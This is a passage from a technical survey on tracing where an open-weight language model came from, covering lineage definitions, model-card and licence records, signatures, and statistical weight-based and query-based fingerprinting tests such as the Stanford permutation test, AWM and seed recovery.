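A model can be derived from another and still look unrelated to it on a respectable test, because similarity can fade. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means cutting smaller models out of it, so both definitions count them as related to it. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller ones came from. But Ritch's distance between the 1B and 8B models is 1.565, which is what one would expect of unrelated models. He attributes the miss to the long distillation that followed the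 pruning.

A shared family name also does not mean that a small model came from a large one. Llama 2 comes in 7B and 13B versions, which Cisco treats as independent because neither model's weights came from the other.

Merges are easier to classify because each parent contributed weights. When Ritch averaged the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, the merged model was about 0.145 from each, roughly half the distance between the two parents. It is harder to decide how small a contribution still counts, because neither definition sets a minimum. A model that supplied 2% of a merge is as much a parent as one that supplied 98%. Transplanted parts raise the same problem. StripedHyena-7B has a different architecture from Mistral-7B, but Zhu and colleagues found layers that the two share.

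Sharing a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, does not make one model a derivative of another under either definition. StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer, but their developers trained them separately. OpenLLaMA's developers copied both the architecture and the tokenizer of Meta's Llama but trained their model from scratch. Any test that classifies OpenLLaMA as a derivative of Llama is detecting the shared design rather than inherited weights, so the model is a useful control.

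Cisco's list of eight exclusions covers most of these cases: independent reproductions such as OpenLLaMA, different sizes in one family, shared seeds and shared vocabularies. It also excludes models with similar names that were trained separately on different text (T5 and mT5), designs that different teams developed independently, models whose dimensions happen to match, and models with the same training objective.

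### Cisco's evidence standard

Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link between two models. The first is official documentation from the releasing organisation that names the parent model and the method. The second is verification of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), which can involve matching hashes, comparing the models layer by layer, or rerunning a script that reproduces the derivation. The third is analysis by an authoritative third party, if it is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Cisco does not accept a link based only on similar architectures and names.

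NVIDIA's Nemotron models show why Cisco distrusts names. Chang and colleagues reviewed the documentation for 46 of them and found that 27 started from Qwen weights, nine from Llama weights and ten from NVIDIA's own.

It is less clear how similar two sets of weights must be before a comparison counts as verification. Chang and colleagues state that statistical similarity between weights does not meet the standard on its own, yet they list layer-by-layer comparison as accepted evidence. Presumably a near-identical match in every layer would pass and a high overall score would not, but many real derivatives fall in between.

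Cisco's software applies a looser standard than its Constitution. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is a free tool that compares two models, or checks one model against a database of about 150 base models. According to its documentation, the tool reports a "Confirmed Match" when the architecture descriptions match closely enough, without considering the weights. Cisco noted when it launched the tool that a configuration file cannot show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently. The shortcut may do little harm in practice. In Cisco's test on 111 pairs of models, the tool made only four mistakes and correctly classed OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated. But it could wrongly match two separately trained models with exactly the same design.

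The Constitution labels a pair of models independent when the evidence is ambiguous. Cisco argues that a false link has immediate consequences, such as an accusation of breaking a licence, whereas manual reviews and audits can still catch a missed link. Bin Adil and Aamir agree that a false accusation is the worst error a lineage tool can make, but their tool has separate verdicts for "no match", "insufficient" evidence and a resemblance that is suggestive but unresolved.

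Separate verdicts seem better for an investigation. For example, an investigator who can only send prompts to the nameless chatbot that refuses nothing has no files to verify and no documentation, and probably no third party has published an analysis. Under Cisco's rule, the chatbot is independent of every known model, which is almost certainly false. Presuming independence is sensible when deciding whom to accuse, but using that presumption to describe where the chatbot came from treats a lack of evidence as a finding, and there may be no later audit to correct it.

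### How far the comparison with code clones goes

The four types of code clone have rough counterparts among models.

| Clone type | What changes in the code | Nearest kind of model | What exact hashes find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comments, spacing and layout | Re-upload under a new name, or the same weights in a new file format | The whole file, or its separate weight matrices |
| 2 | Names, data types and fixed values | Quantised copy | Usually nothing |
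| 3 | Some of the statements | Fine-tune, pruned model or merge | Only the matrices that the modifier left alone |
| 4 | Everything except the job it does | Student of a teacher model, or independent reproduction | Nothing |

The comparison fails because a program's structure is distinctive, whereas unrelated models can share the same structure. MOSS can replace every variable name with the same letter and still detect a copied program. Ignoring a model's weights in the same way would leave only its architecture, and OpenLLaMA would look like a copy of Llama.

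A type 3 clone also keeps some stretches of code exactly as they were, which is why winnowing can find it. Fine-tuning may leave no such stretches, because it can shift almost every number slightly. Here is the top row of the small invented matrix from the first section again:

```
before    0.412  -0.087  0.233
after     0.413  -0.085  0.232
```

No entry is the same in both rows, so their hashes are unrelated. Their cosine similarity, however, is 0.99999. This measure compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Comparing real models, Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a four-bit copy of it, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

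A hash of a whole file still finds exact re-uploads. *ZipLLM* (2025) describes a storage system that also hashes each weight matrix separately, which finds matrices that a modifier left unchanged, even in a different repository. Format conversion can prevent a match, because the usual converter for one popular format reorders some matrix rows in Llama-type models. An exact match between large trained matrices is far stronger evidence of copying than a match between a few lines of code, because separate training runs do not arrive at the same millions of numbers by chance.

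A derivative's closest relative is often a sibling or an intermediate version, so a tool that reports the nearest match could name the wrong ancestor. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses models by storing only their differences from similar ones. For five variants of Qwen2.5-3B, using the original pretrained model as the reference saved 29% of the space, while choosing the best reference model for each variant saved 47%.

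### What publishers declare

Investigators can avoid much of this work if the publisher has stated where a model came from. On Hugging Face, the usual place is the model card, a page of documentation with a short block of structured fields at the top. The hobbyist in the chatbot example might have written:

```
license: apache-2.0
base_model: large-company/model-8b
```

Hugging Face turns the second line into a tag that links the derivative to its parent. Researchers rely on these tags to count derivatives. For example, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses them to measure which developers' models people build on, excluding copies merely repackaged to run on personal computers.

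The `base_model` field is optional and Hugging Face does not verify it, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. It is much less reliable than an entry in a software manifest, because a program with a missing entry may not build, while most models run the same whether the field is right, wrong or empty. Adapters are an exception, since they are useless without the correct base model.

Most publishers don't declare a base model. Lan and colleagues examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found a declaration in only 25.8%. Declarations were more common among popular models, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth had none. In the less popular part of the site, which contains most of its models, the share without a declaration was consistently above 88%. An earlier study that Bin Adil and Aamir cite put the share of models without documented parentage at more than 60%.

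A model pretrained from scratch has no parent to declare, so an empty field is not always an omission. Such models seem to be rare, though. Lan and colleagues counted 99.6% of the models on the site in 2025 as fine-tuned.

The text of a model card sometimes names the parent when the structured fields do not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a test in which software has to name a model's parent after the test's makers have removed those fields. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so always ranking it second would give 0.5. A method that used only the pattern of links between models scored 0.549. Moving any model named in the card's text to the top of the list raised the score to 0.831. The tested models all had a known parent, so the text is probably less helpful for the millions of models whose publishers declared nothing.

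Many models have no card to search. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models and found cards for 67% of them. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and around 30% of derivatives have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Investigators therefore tend to have the least documentation for the obscure derivatives at the end of a lineage, which are the models that most need explaining.

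### Wrong declarations

Wrong declarations are harder to count than missing ones, because someone has to identify the true parent first. Ritch used his distance measure to audit a set of open models on Hugging Face and found several whose stated parents may be wrong.

Some errors are probably accidental. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. Researchers also mislabel models. One published benchmark apparently errs in listing an NVIDIA model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. NVIDIA's card names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the parent, and Ritch's distance between the model and Qwen2.5-7B was 1.567, similar to that between unrelated models.

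Models with different labels can also be identical. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a study that hashed every Pythia file before using it. In a widely mirrored release of Pythia-2.8B, the standard version had the same weights as the version trained on deduplicated text.

Other cases look less innocent. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A publisher can also falsely claim to have trained a model from scratch, and Cisco points out that often nobody checks. Skilled people have exposed some false claims, but Bin Adil and Aamir describe these investigations as improvised, and obscure models are rarely investigated.

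### Licences that change on the way down

A base model's licence often restricts what people may do with its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues compared the declared licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, about 48,000 cases. The changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions, so someone who downloads the child sees only the permissive label.

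A change of licence may not be a breach, because some licences allow it and the declared parent may be wrong. When He and colleagues checked suspected licence conflicts in copied code, they confirmed only 12%, so the share of real violations among models could be well below 15%. However, Laufer and colleagues could only examine declared links. Where records are missing, users may unknowingly adopt a model that violates a licence, as *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out.

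Even permissive licences usually require copies to keep the licence text and a notice naming the rights holder. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found both in only 3.2% of the models with a permissive label. Where models had a notice, only 5.75% of their links to applications preserved it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that licences written specially for machine learning, which often restrict use, survived the step from model to application in 0.4% of cases. The chatbot service's own code and documents would therefore probably not lead an investigator back to the base model.

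### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends a software inventory to cover models, datasets and their licences. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main software inventory formats, now have fields for AI. Chang and colleagues suggest that an AIBOM could record the base checkpoints, each merge or other derivation step, any teacher models, and who can still update the model after release. A complete and accurate AIBOM would give an investigator most of the information needed to trace a model to its base.

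Current AIBOMs are far from that. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The free tool they used, from the security non-profit OWASP, collects what the publisher has put on the site and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and the highest was 68.7.

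Those numbers overstate how well the models are documented. Every model earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as the format and version of the AIBOM, which the tool can fill in without any information about the model. Coverage of the model-card fields averaged only 19.5%. A licence was present for 73% of the models and a training dataset for 39%. Only 211 models had a description that the researchers considered meaningful. Less popular models would probably score lower.

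The score also counts any filled-in field, even if the entry is false. If the hobbyist names the wrong base model on the card, the generated AIBOM can repeat the mistake in machine-readable form. Software bills of materials have the same weakness, but an SCA tool can check them against the code. The nearest equivalent for models is a tool such as Cisco's or Bin Adil and Aamir's, which compares the weights with a database of known base models.

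### What a signature proves

Developers can protect a file against tampering by signing it. They compute a hash of the file and sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it.

Cisco's kit is an example, although it is a program, not a model. Its page on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, includes a signed record of the file's hash, the repository and exact version of the source code, and the automated process that built the package. The record is also in the public log of Sigstore, a service for signing software. Anyone who downloads the kit can confirm that it came from Cisco's repository and that nobody altered it on the way. A developer could sign a model's checkpoint in much the same way.

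A signature cannot show that the signer's statements are true. The hobbyist could strip the safeguards from a model, write "trained from scratch" on the card and sign both files, and every signature check would succeed. The original developer's signature also does not cover derivatives, because any change to the weights, even routine quantisation, produces a different file.

Signing each step would help more. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed AIBOM during training, with hashes of the inputs and the resulting model. If every modifier used it, an investigator could follow the hashes from the finished model back to the base. Other systems produce the record with special hardware, which makes it harder to falsify. But all these systems depend on the modifier choosing to use them, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can publish it unsigned.

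Signatures are more useful for authenticating the base model. To test whether a suspect model came from a particular base model, an investigator needs a genuine copy of that base model, and the mislabelled Pythia files show that a popular mirror may not supply one. A signature from the original developer would let the investigator confirm that a copy is genuine.

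## Tracing a model's origin from its weights

If the company that hosts the nameless chatbot hands over the model's files, the investigator can compare the weights with those of an authentic copy of a suspected base model. They will almost never be identical, so the investigator needs to know how similar the weights of unrelated models can be. Methods for tracing weights differ most in how they establish this.

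### Why descent leaves a mark

Many different sets of weights work about equally well, and which one pretraining reaches depends on the random numbers it starts from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. As Bin Adil and Aamir point out, the 2024 paper on the tracing method HuRef found that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weights.

The order of a model's hidden units is one example of what a derivative inherits. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which turns its input into several thousand intermediate values and then combines them into an output. Each value comes from one hidden unit, which has its own row of weights for reading the input and its own column for writing to the output. If two units swap places and take their weights with them, the block still computes exactly the same thing. One unit might respond to French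 text and another to dates, but the task doesn't determine which is number 17 and which is number 4,052. A fine-tune inherits this arbitrary order from its base model, while a separately trained model has a different order even if it has learned much the same things.

### The Stanford permutation test

Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test on this fact. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights.

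The investigator makes many copies of the first model and randomly reorders the hidden units in each. If the two models are independent, each shuffled copy is just as likely a result of the first model's training as the original. The random starting weights favour no order, and the usual training methods treat all units alike, so starting with the same units in a different order would have produced the same finished units in that order. An independent second model is therefore not expected to resemble the original more than it resembles the shuffled copies.

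The p-value measures how unusual the real model is among its copies:

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

Here T is the number of shuffled copies, and k is how many of them are at least as similar to the second model as the unshuffled first model is. If the models are independent, the p-value is 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time.

In this invented example, each model has four hidden units with two incoming weights each. Model B is a fine-tune of model A, and model C comes from a separate training run.

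```
unit     model A          model B          model C
1      ( 0.9,  0.1)     ( 0.8,  0.2)     (-0.3,  0.5)
2      (-0.2,  0.8)     (-0.1,  0.9)     ( 0.7,  0.5)
3      ( 0.5, -0.7)     ( 0.5, -0.6)     (-0.8,  0.1)
4      (-0.6, -0.4)     (-0.7, -0.3)     ( 0.2, -0.9)
```

The squared differences between matching entries of A and B add up to a distance of 0.07. Four units have only 24 possible orders, so all of them can be tried. The other 23 orders of A are all at least 1.59 from B, so the real order ranks first and p is 1/24, or about 0.04. The distance between A and C is 5.72, and 15 of the other orders bring A closer to C. The real order therefore ranks 16th and p is 16/24, or about 0.67, so the test gives no reason to think that A and C are related.

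The p-value is valid for any measure of similarity, though a poor measure will miss more relationships. Its validity depends on assumptions about how only one of the two models was trained. A developer that trained its own model in the usual way can therefore test a suspect model without relying on the publisher's claims about it.

With 99 shuffled copies, p cannot fall below 0.01, and much smaller values would take far more computing. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut. They pair each unit of the first model with a unit of the second so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then check whether the pairs follow the original order. For A and B, the pairing is 1, 2, 3, 4. For A and C it is 2, 1, 4, 3. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, and the rank correlation measures how close a pairing is to the original one:

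r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

In this formula, h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. The correlation is 1 for A and B. For A and C it is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6, which is weak evidence because five of the 24 possible orders give a correlation at least that high, so p is about 0.21. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, so a near-perfect pairing by chance is practically impossible. Each layer's units can be shuffled separately, which makes the layers' p-values independent and lets the researchers combine them into one.

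Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. With the shortcut, every related pair had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Comparing the weights of Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, the separately trained imitation of Llama, gave a p-value of 0.36.

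One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as were used in Llama 2's pretraining. Even this much training did not change the order of the hidden units enough to hide the relationship. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

Raw measures of similarity did worse. Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-token predictions than two unrelated models did. Earlier researchers had also found that the raw distance between two models' weights is sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shuffling solves this by putting the distances on a common scale. In effect, the shuffled copies are control models that have the same architecture as the original and take almost no computation to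 make.

### Aligning the hidden units first

The first test requires both models to have the same architecture and the suspect's units to be in their inherited order. If someone has rearranged the units, the suspect works as before, but the test will probably miss the relationship. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases.

In most current models, a hidden unit has two rows of incoming weights, known as the gate and up rows, and multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both rows together, because moving only one would change what the model computes. The second test pairs the units of the two models twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values, and checks whether the two pairings agree, so it works even if the units have been reordered. If a modifier has rearranged a derivative's four units, the gate values might give the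 pairing 3, 1, 4, 2, and the up values would give the same pairing. With an unrelated model, the two pairings might be 2, 1, 4, 3 and 4, 2, 1, 3.

This test also works when the models differ in width or number of layers, because the investigator can compare any layer of one with any layer of the other. For Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues could identify which hidden units Meta had probably kept. The first feed-forward block had shrunk from 14,336 units to 8,192, and the remaining units came from all over the original block. For older designs without gate rows, such as GPT-2, the researchers first train a gated block to imitate the original one and then test the imitation. This gave a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes.

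They also took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced the feed-forward block in each of its 32 layers in turn with one trained from scratch to do the same job. The replaced layer still matched its counterpart in Llama 2 every time, and the weakest match had a p-value of around 10⁻²⁶.

However, this test's p-values are no longer exact. The researchers conjecture that nobody can reorder the gate rows separately from the up rows without changing the output, but they have not proved that the test's results behave like true p-values. Their evidence is that the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. They also trained two models with the same design and data but different starting weights and data order, and found no false match at any of four stages of training. An investigator also has to run both models on sample text, whereas the first test can work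 from the files alone.

### AWM and the older methods it replaced

Another way to deal with rearranged weights is to undo the rearrangement before comparing them. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with the embedding table, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each dimension of the model's internal state. Using the tokens that both models share, AWM pairs the columns of the two tables by similarity, allowing for reversed signs. This shows which dimensions of the two models correspond. AWM then uses the pairing to align the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, and compares these matrices layer by layer.

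For the comparison it uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of whether two matrices have the same internal pattern. From a matrix X, it computes the table

K = X·Xᵀ

which gives the similarity of every row of X to every other row. CKA then measures how well the tables from two models agree. If somebody rotates all the rows together, the entries of X change but K stays the same, just as turning a map leaves the distances between towns unchanged.

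Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change, and on 90 unrelated pairs. They compared it with HuRef, which some of the same researchers had developed, and with REEF. HuRef compares products of weight matrices that stay the same when the weights are rearranged in certain ways. REEF runs both models on the same questions and uses CKA to compare their internal states. The table gives the share of related pairs that each method detected when the threshold allowed at most 1% false matches. With 90 unrelated pairs, that means no false matches.

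| How developers changed the base model | AWM | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Adding images, video or sound | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Upcycling (copying layers to build a larger model) | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Pruning | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| All 60 pairs | 100% | 87% | 30% |

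AWM's result was perfect, but one case was close. On a scale of 0 to 100, most fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored above 99, and the highest score for any unrelated pair was 1.5. The paper reports the harder cases only as standard deviations above the unrelated average, but these can be converted back to the original scale. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, scored about 38, Llama 3.2 3B about 30, and Llama 3.2 1B only about 4. The 1B model is also the one that Ritch's distance measure classed as unrelated to its parent. Slightly longer retraining after the pruning might have caused AWM to miss it too.

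The 90 unrelated pairs also come from just 20 models, so they provide little information about how often AWM would give a false match among thousands of comparisons. A score of 99 is still overwhelming evidence of a match, but relying on a score of 4 would require many more controls.

REEF's main problem is false matches. It scored Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA at 94.8 out of 100, while AWM scored them at 0.7. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to two causes. The first is a bias in the standard version of CKA, which gave two sets of random numbers, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, a score of 0.976 out of 1. In so many dimensions, random rows are nearly unrelated, so the largest entries in each table are on the diagonal, where each row is compared with itself. Every table has that diagonal, so any two tables look alike.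 A corrected version, which AWM uses, leaves out the diagonal and scored the same random numbers at 0.001.

The second cause is that separately trained models really do develop similar internal states. Tang and colleagues compared seven unrelated models with the corrected measure and found an average similarity of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training accounts for much of the similarity. Qwen3-1.7B was even slightly closer to the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B than to its own instruction-tuned version. Models can therefore have similar internal states because they learned the same things, and REEF cannot distinguish this from descent. AWM applies CKA to the weights themselves, where the tests show no such convergence. Tang and colleagues propose comparing how the internal state changes from one layer to the next, which separated the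 model families better in their tests.

### Residual and spectral signatures

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method that needs neither sample text nor an alignment of the hidden units. Each layer of a language model adds a correction to a running internal state. Multiplying a feed-forward block's output matrix by its input matrix gives a square matrix M, which roughly describes this correction. The order of the hidden units doesn't affect M, because the multiplication sums over them.

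Training gives M a strong diagonal in every model, related or not, so the method subtracts the average of the diagonal entries:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small invented case looks like this:

```
   M                shared part         R
-0.5   0.1          -0.4   0.0         -0.1   0.1
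 0.2  -0.3           0.0  -0.4          0.2   0.1
```

The method scores two models by averaging the cosine similarity between their remainders at each layer. Compared with Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996, while seven separately trained models all scored 0.0004 or less. Code Llama scored 0.336 after heavy continued pretraining, which weakened the signal considerably but did not remove it. In tests on small models, students distilled from a teacher but trained from fresh weights scored about 0.002, so distillation alone did not make a model look like a descendant of its teacher.

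Thakur and Khoury report a match when the score is higher than that of every unrelated model they tried. With n unrelated models as controls, the smallest possible p-value under this rule is 1/(n + 1). The Llama 2 study used seven, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/8, despite the large gap between 0.336 and 0.0004. The Stanford permutation test avoids this limit because it generates its own controls.

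Spectral methods compare the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) uses the singular values of products of attention matrices. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reduces each matrix to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the measure of size used for the small matrix in the first section. The method computes this size for every layer in two models and correlates the two resulting curves. The dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu model derives from Qwen centred on a similar curve.

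Chen and colleagues tested their score on more than 110 pairs of models. Pairs with a common base scored close to 1, pairs of different sizes from one series scored lower, and unrelated pairs scored lowest. AWM does not separate the last two groups, which Chen and colleagues consider a weakness but which is arguably a strength for tracing descent. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, for example, share a developer and a recipe, but they count as independent under Cisco's definition because they are different sizes in one family. A score that rises for such pairs may help identify a model's developer, but it could also suggest a parent that contributed no weights.

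The second measure compares the directions in which the matrices stretch their inputs, and is more useful for telling close relatives apart. Most scores are nearly 1 for any fine-tune, but on this measure a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on a tenth of a public instruction dataset scored 0.976 against its base, one fine-tuned on the whole dataset scored 0.889, and the official instruction-tuned version scored 0.814. An investigator could use such differences to judge how extensively somebody had retrained a model.

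The methods' limits differ enough that an investigator would want to use more than one.

| Method | Copes with rearranged weights | Copes with different shapes | How it judges a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, first test | No | No | Exact p-value |
| Stanford, second test | Yes | Yes | Behaves like a p-value in tests |
| AWM | Yes | Yes, but weak after heavy pruning | Against unrelated pairs |
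| Thakur and Khoury | Yes, for common rearrangements | No, needs the same depth and width | Against unrelated models of the same design |
| Chen and colleagues, size curves | Partly | Yes | Against groups of known pairs |

None of the scores shows which of two related models came first.

### Scanning a model against a database

All these methods compare two models, but an investigator may not have a particular base model in mind. SCA tools solve this problem with a database of known components. The closest equivalent for models is the scan mode of Cisco's Model Provenance Kit. Its database contains roughly 150 base models from more than 45 families, ranging from 135 million to over 70 billion weights.

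The kit begins with metadata, much as an SCA tool begins with the manifest. If the architecture descriptions do not settle the matter, it loads the weights and computes five signals:

- the similarities between the embeddings of different tokens
- the sizes of those embeddings, which partly reflect how common each token was in the training text
- the weights of the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning changes very little
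- the way the size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the direct cosine similarity between a sample of matching weights

The kit combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a match. If it cannot compute a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it relies on the others. It also compares the tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score.

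Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. The kit found every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy, including those that another organisation had released under a new name, and correctly rejected unrelated models that shared a tokenizer. The four errors all involved extreme changes, in which a developer had either distilled a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or replaced the whole vocabulary before continuing the pretraining on specialist text. Cisco regards these cases as fundamental limits of comparing weights in pairs. Under the Stanford definition, missing a distilled student that started from its own random weights would not be an error.

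The modelDNA tool from Bin Adil and Aamir works in a similar way, with 37 base models in its database. It takes about two minutes and downloads only a sample of the weights, 100 to 300 megabytes of the 15 gigabytes in a typical 7B model. It always samples the same positions, so samples from any two models of the same shape can be compared directly. In a test with 15 public models and eight candidate bases, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the candidates included it, and made no false matches among the other 107 pairs.

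The matching samples also make it possible to work out the recipe of a merged model. Suppose a weight is 0.412 in the base model, 0.432 in a fine-tune and 0.418 in a merge of the two. The merge has moved 0.006 of the 0.020 between them, so the fine-tune contributed 30%. One weight proves nothing, since many mixtures could produce the same number, but modelDNA fits the proportions to about half a million weights at once. With x₀ for the sample from the base model, x₁, x₂ and so on for the other parents, and y for the merge, it solves

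y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

where each β is one parent's share. For one merge with a published recipe, the recovered shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. A sibling of the real parent can produce a weak false signal, so the tool reports an ambiguous result unless adding a second parent clearly improves the fit.

Like an SCA tool, either scanner may miss or misidentify a parent that is not in its database.

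### Recovering the starting values

A model's random starting weights can serve as a fingerprint if enough of them survives training. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SeedPrints* that these weights leave lasting traces. They also warn that detecting descent after fine-tuning is comparatively easy, so success at it may give a false sense of security.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* took this idea further, mainly to find out which chips Chinese companies had used. Its author, Will DePue, recovered traces of the starting values from published weights and searched for the random seed and hardware that would reproduce them. The arrangement of a seed's random numbers in the weights depends on the chip, so a match can reveal both the seed and the chip.

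Very faint traces of the starting values are enough for this because models have so many weights. The correlation between n pairs of unrelated numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is about 0.00003 for a billion weights. A correlation of 0.001 between the finished weights and the right starting values would be more than 30 times that, or more than 30 sigma. Unemployment Labs searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement, and the best match among that many should reach about 8 sigma by chance. For the six models it linked to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. Its results also matched the developer's public statement for all 24 models whose hardware was already known.

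The analysis found that Kimi K3.1-Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, started from the same seed as Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs suggests that it may be K3 with further training. Another model from the same company, Kimi K2.7-Code, is built on older weights but contains a small part that matches newer chips. The analysis can therefore show that parts of a model have different histories.

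A recovered seed identifies a training run from a single model's files, whereas the other methods need a copy of the suspected parent or a stored fingerprint of it. The seed could link two derivatives even if their common base model had never been published.

But a shared seed is weaker evidence of descent than shared finished weights, because a developer could reuse a seed for two separate training runs, as with the two Pythia models that Ritch compared. If K3.1-Pro is K3 with further training, its weights should still be close to K3's, and any of the pairwise methods could check this.

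If the nameless chatbot turned out to have K3's seed, the investigator would look first at K3, K3.1-Pro and their known derivatives. They would still have to compare the chatbot's weights with those of each model to find its closest relative.

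## Tracing a model's origin from its answers

Until investigators get the model's files, they can only send prompts to the unidentified chatbot and read its answers. Asking it which model it is does not help much. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A service's operator can also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each user's message. In Tian's tests, a suitable system prompt made every substitute model give the name of the model it had replaced.

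Other answers are more informative, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. A derivative often finishes a sentence with the same word as its base model, or picks the same wrong answer to an exam question. But unrelated models also agree much of the time, because they learned from similar text. The Stanford researchers had the weights, so they could create controls by shuffling one model's hidden units. Shuffling doesn't change a model's answers, so an investigator who can only query the models needs another way to find out how often unrelated models agree.

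### Comparing the next word

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and a set of other real models that serve as controls. They look only at the first token of each reply.

The prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". The researchers avoid openings like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. Many services choose each token partly at random, so the investigator can send a prompt several times and use the most common first token.

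The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match:

μ = matching first tokens / number of prompts

No fixed value of μ shows that one model descends from another. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium are two sizes of the same design and were trained separately, yet they matched on 64% of prompts. The average for pairs of pretrained models in the same collection was 33%. The tester therefore checks whether the suspect agrees with its supposed parent more often than with any of the controls.

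Suppose the investigator sends 1,000 prompts, and the chatbot agrees with the suspected parent on 62% of them and with the closest control on 54%. A z-test measures how large this gap is compared with the variation that the random choice of prompts would cause. With T prompts, and m for the average of the two shares, here 0.58:

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(2 · m · (1 − m) / T) = 0.08 / 0.022 ≈ 3.6

If the chatbot were really no closer to the suspected parent than to this control, a gap at least that large would have a probability of about 0.00015. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a z of about 1.1 and a p-value of 0.13, which is not statistically significant.

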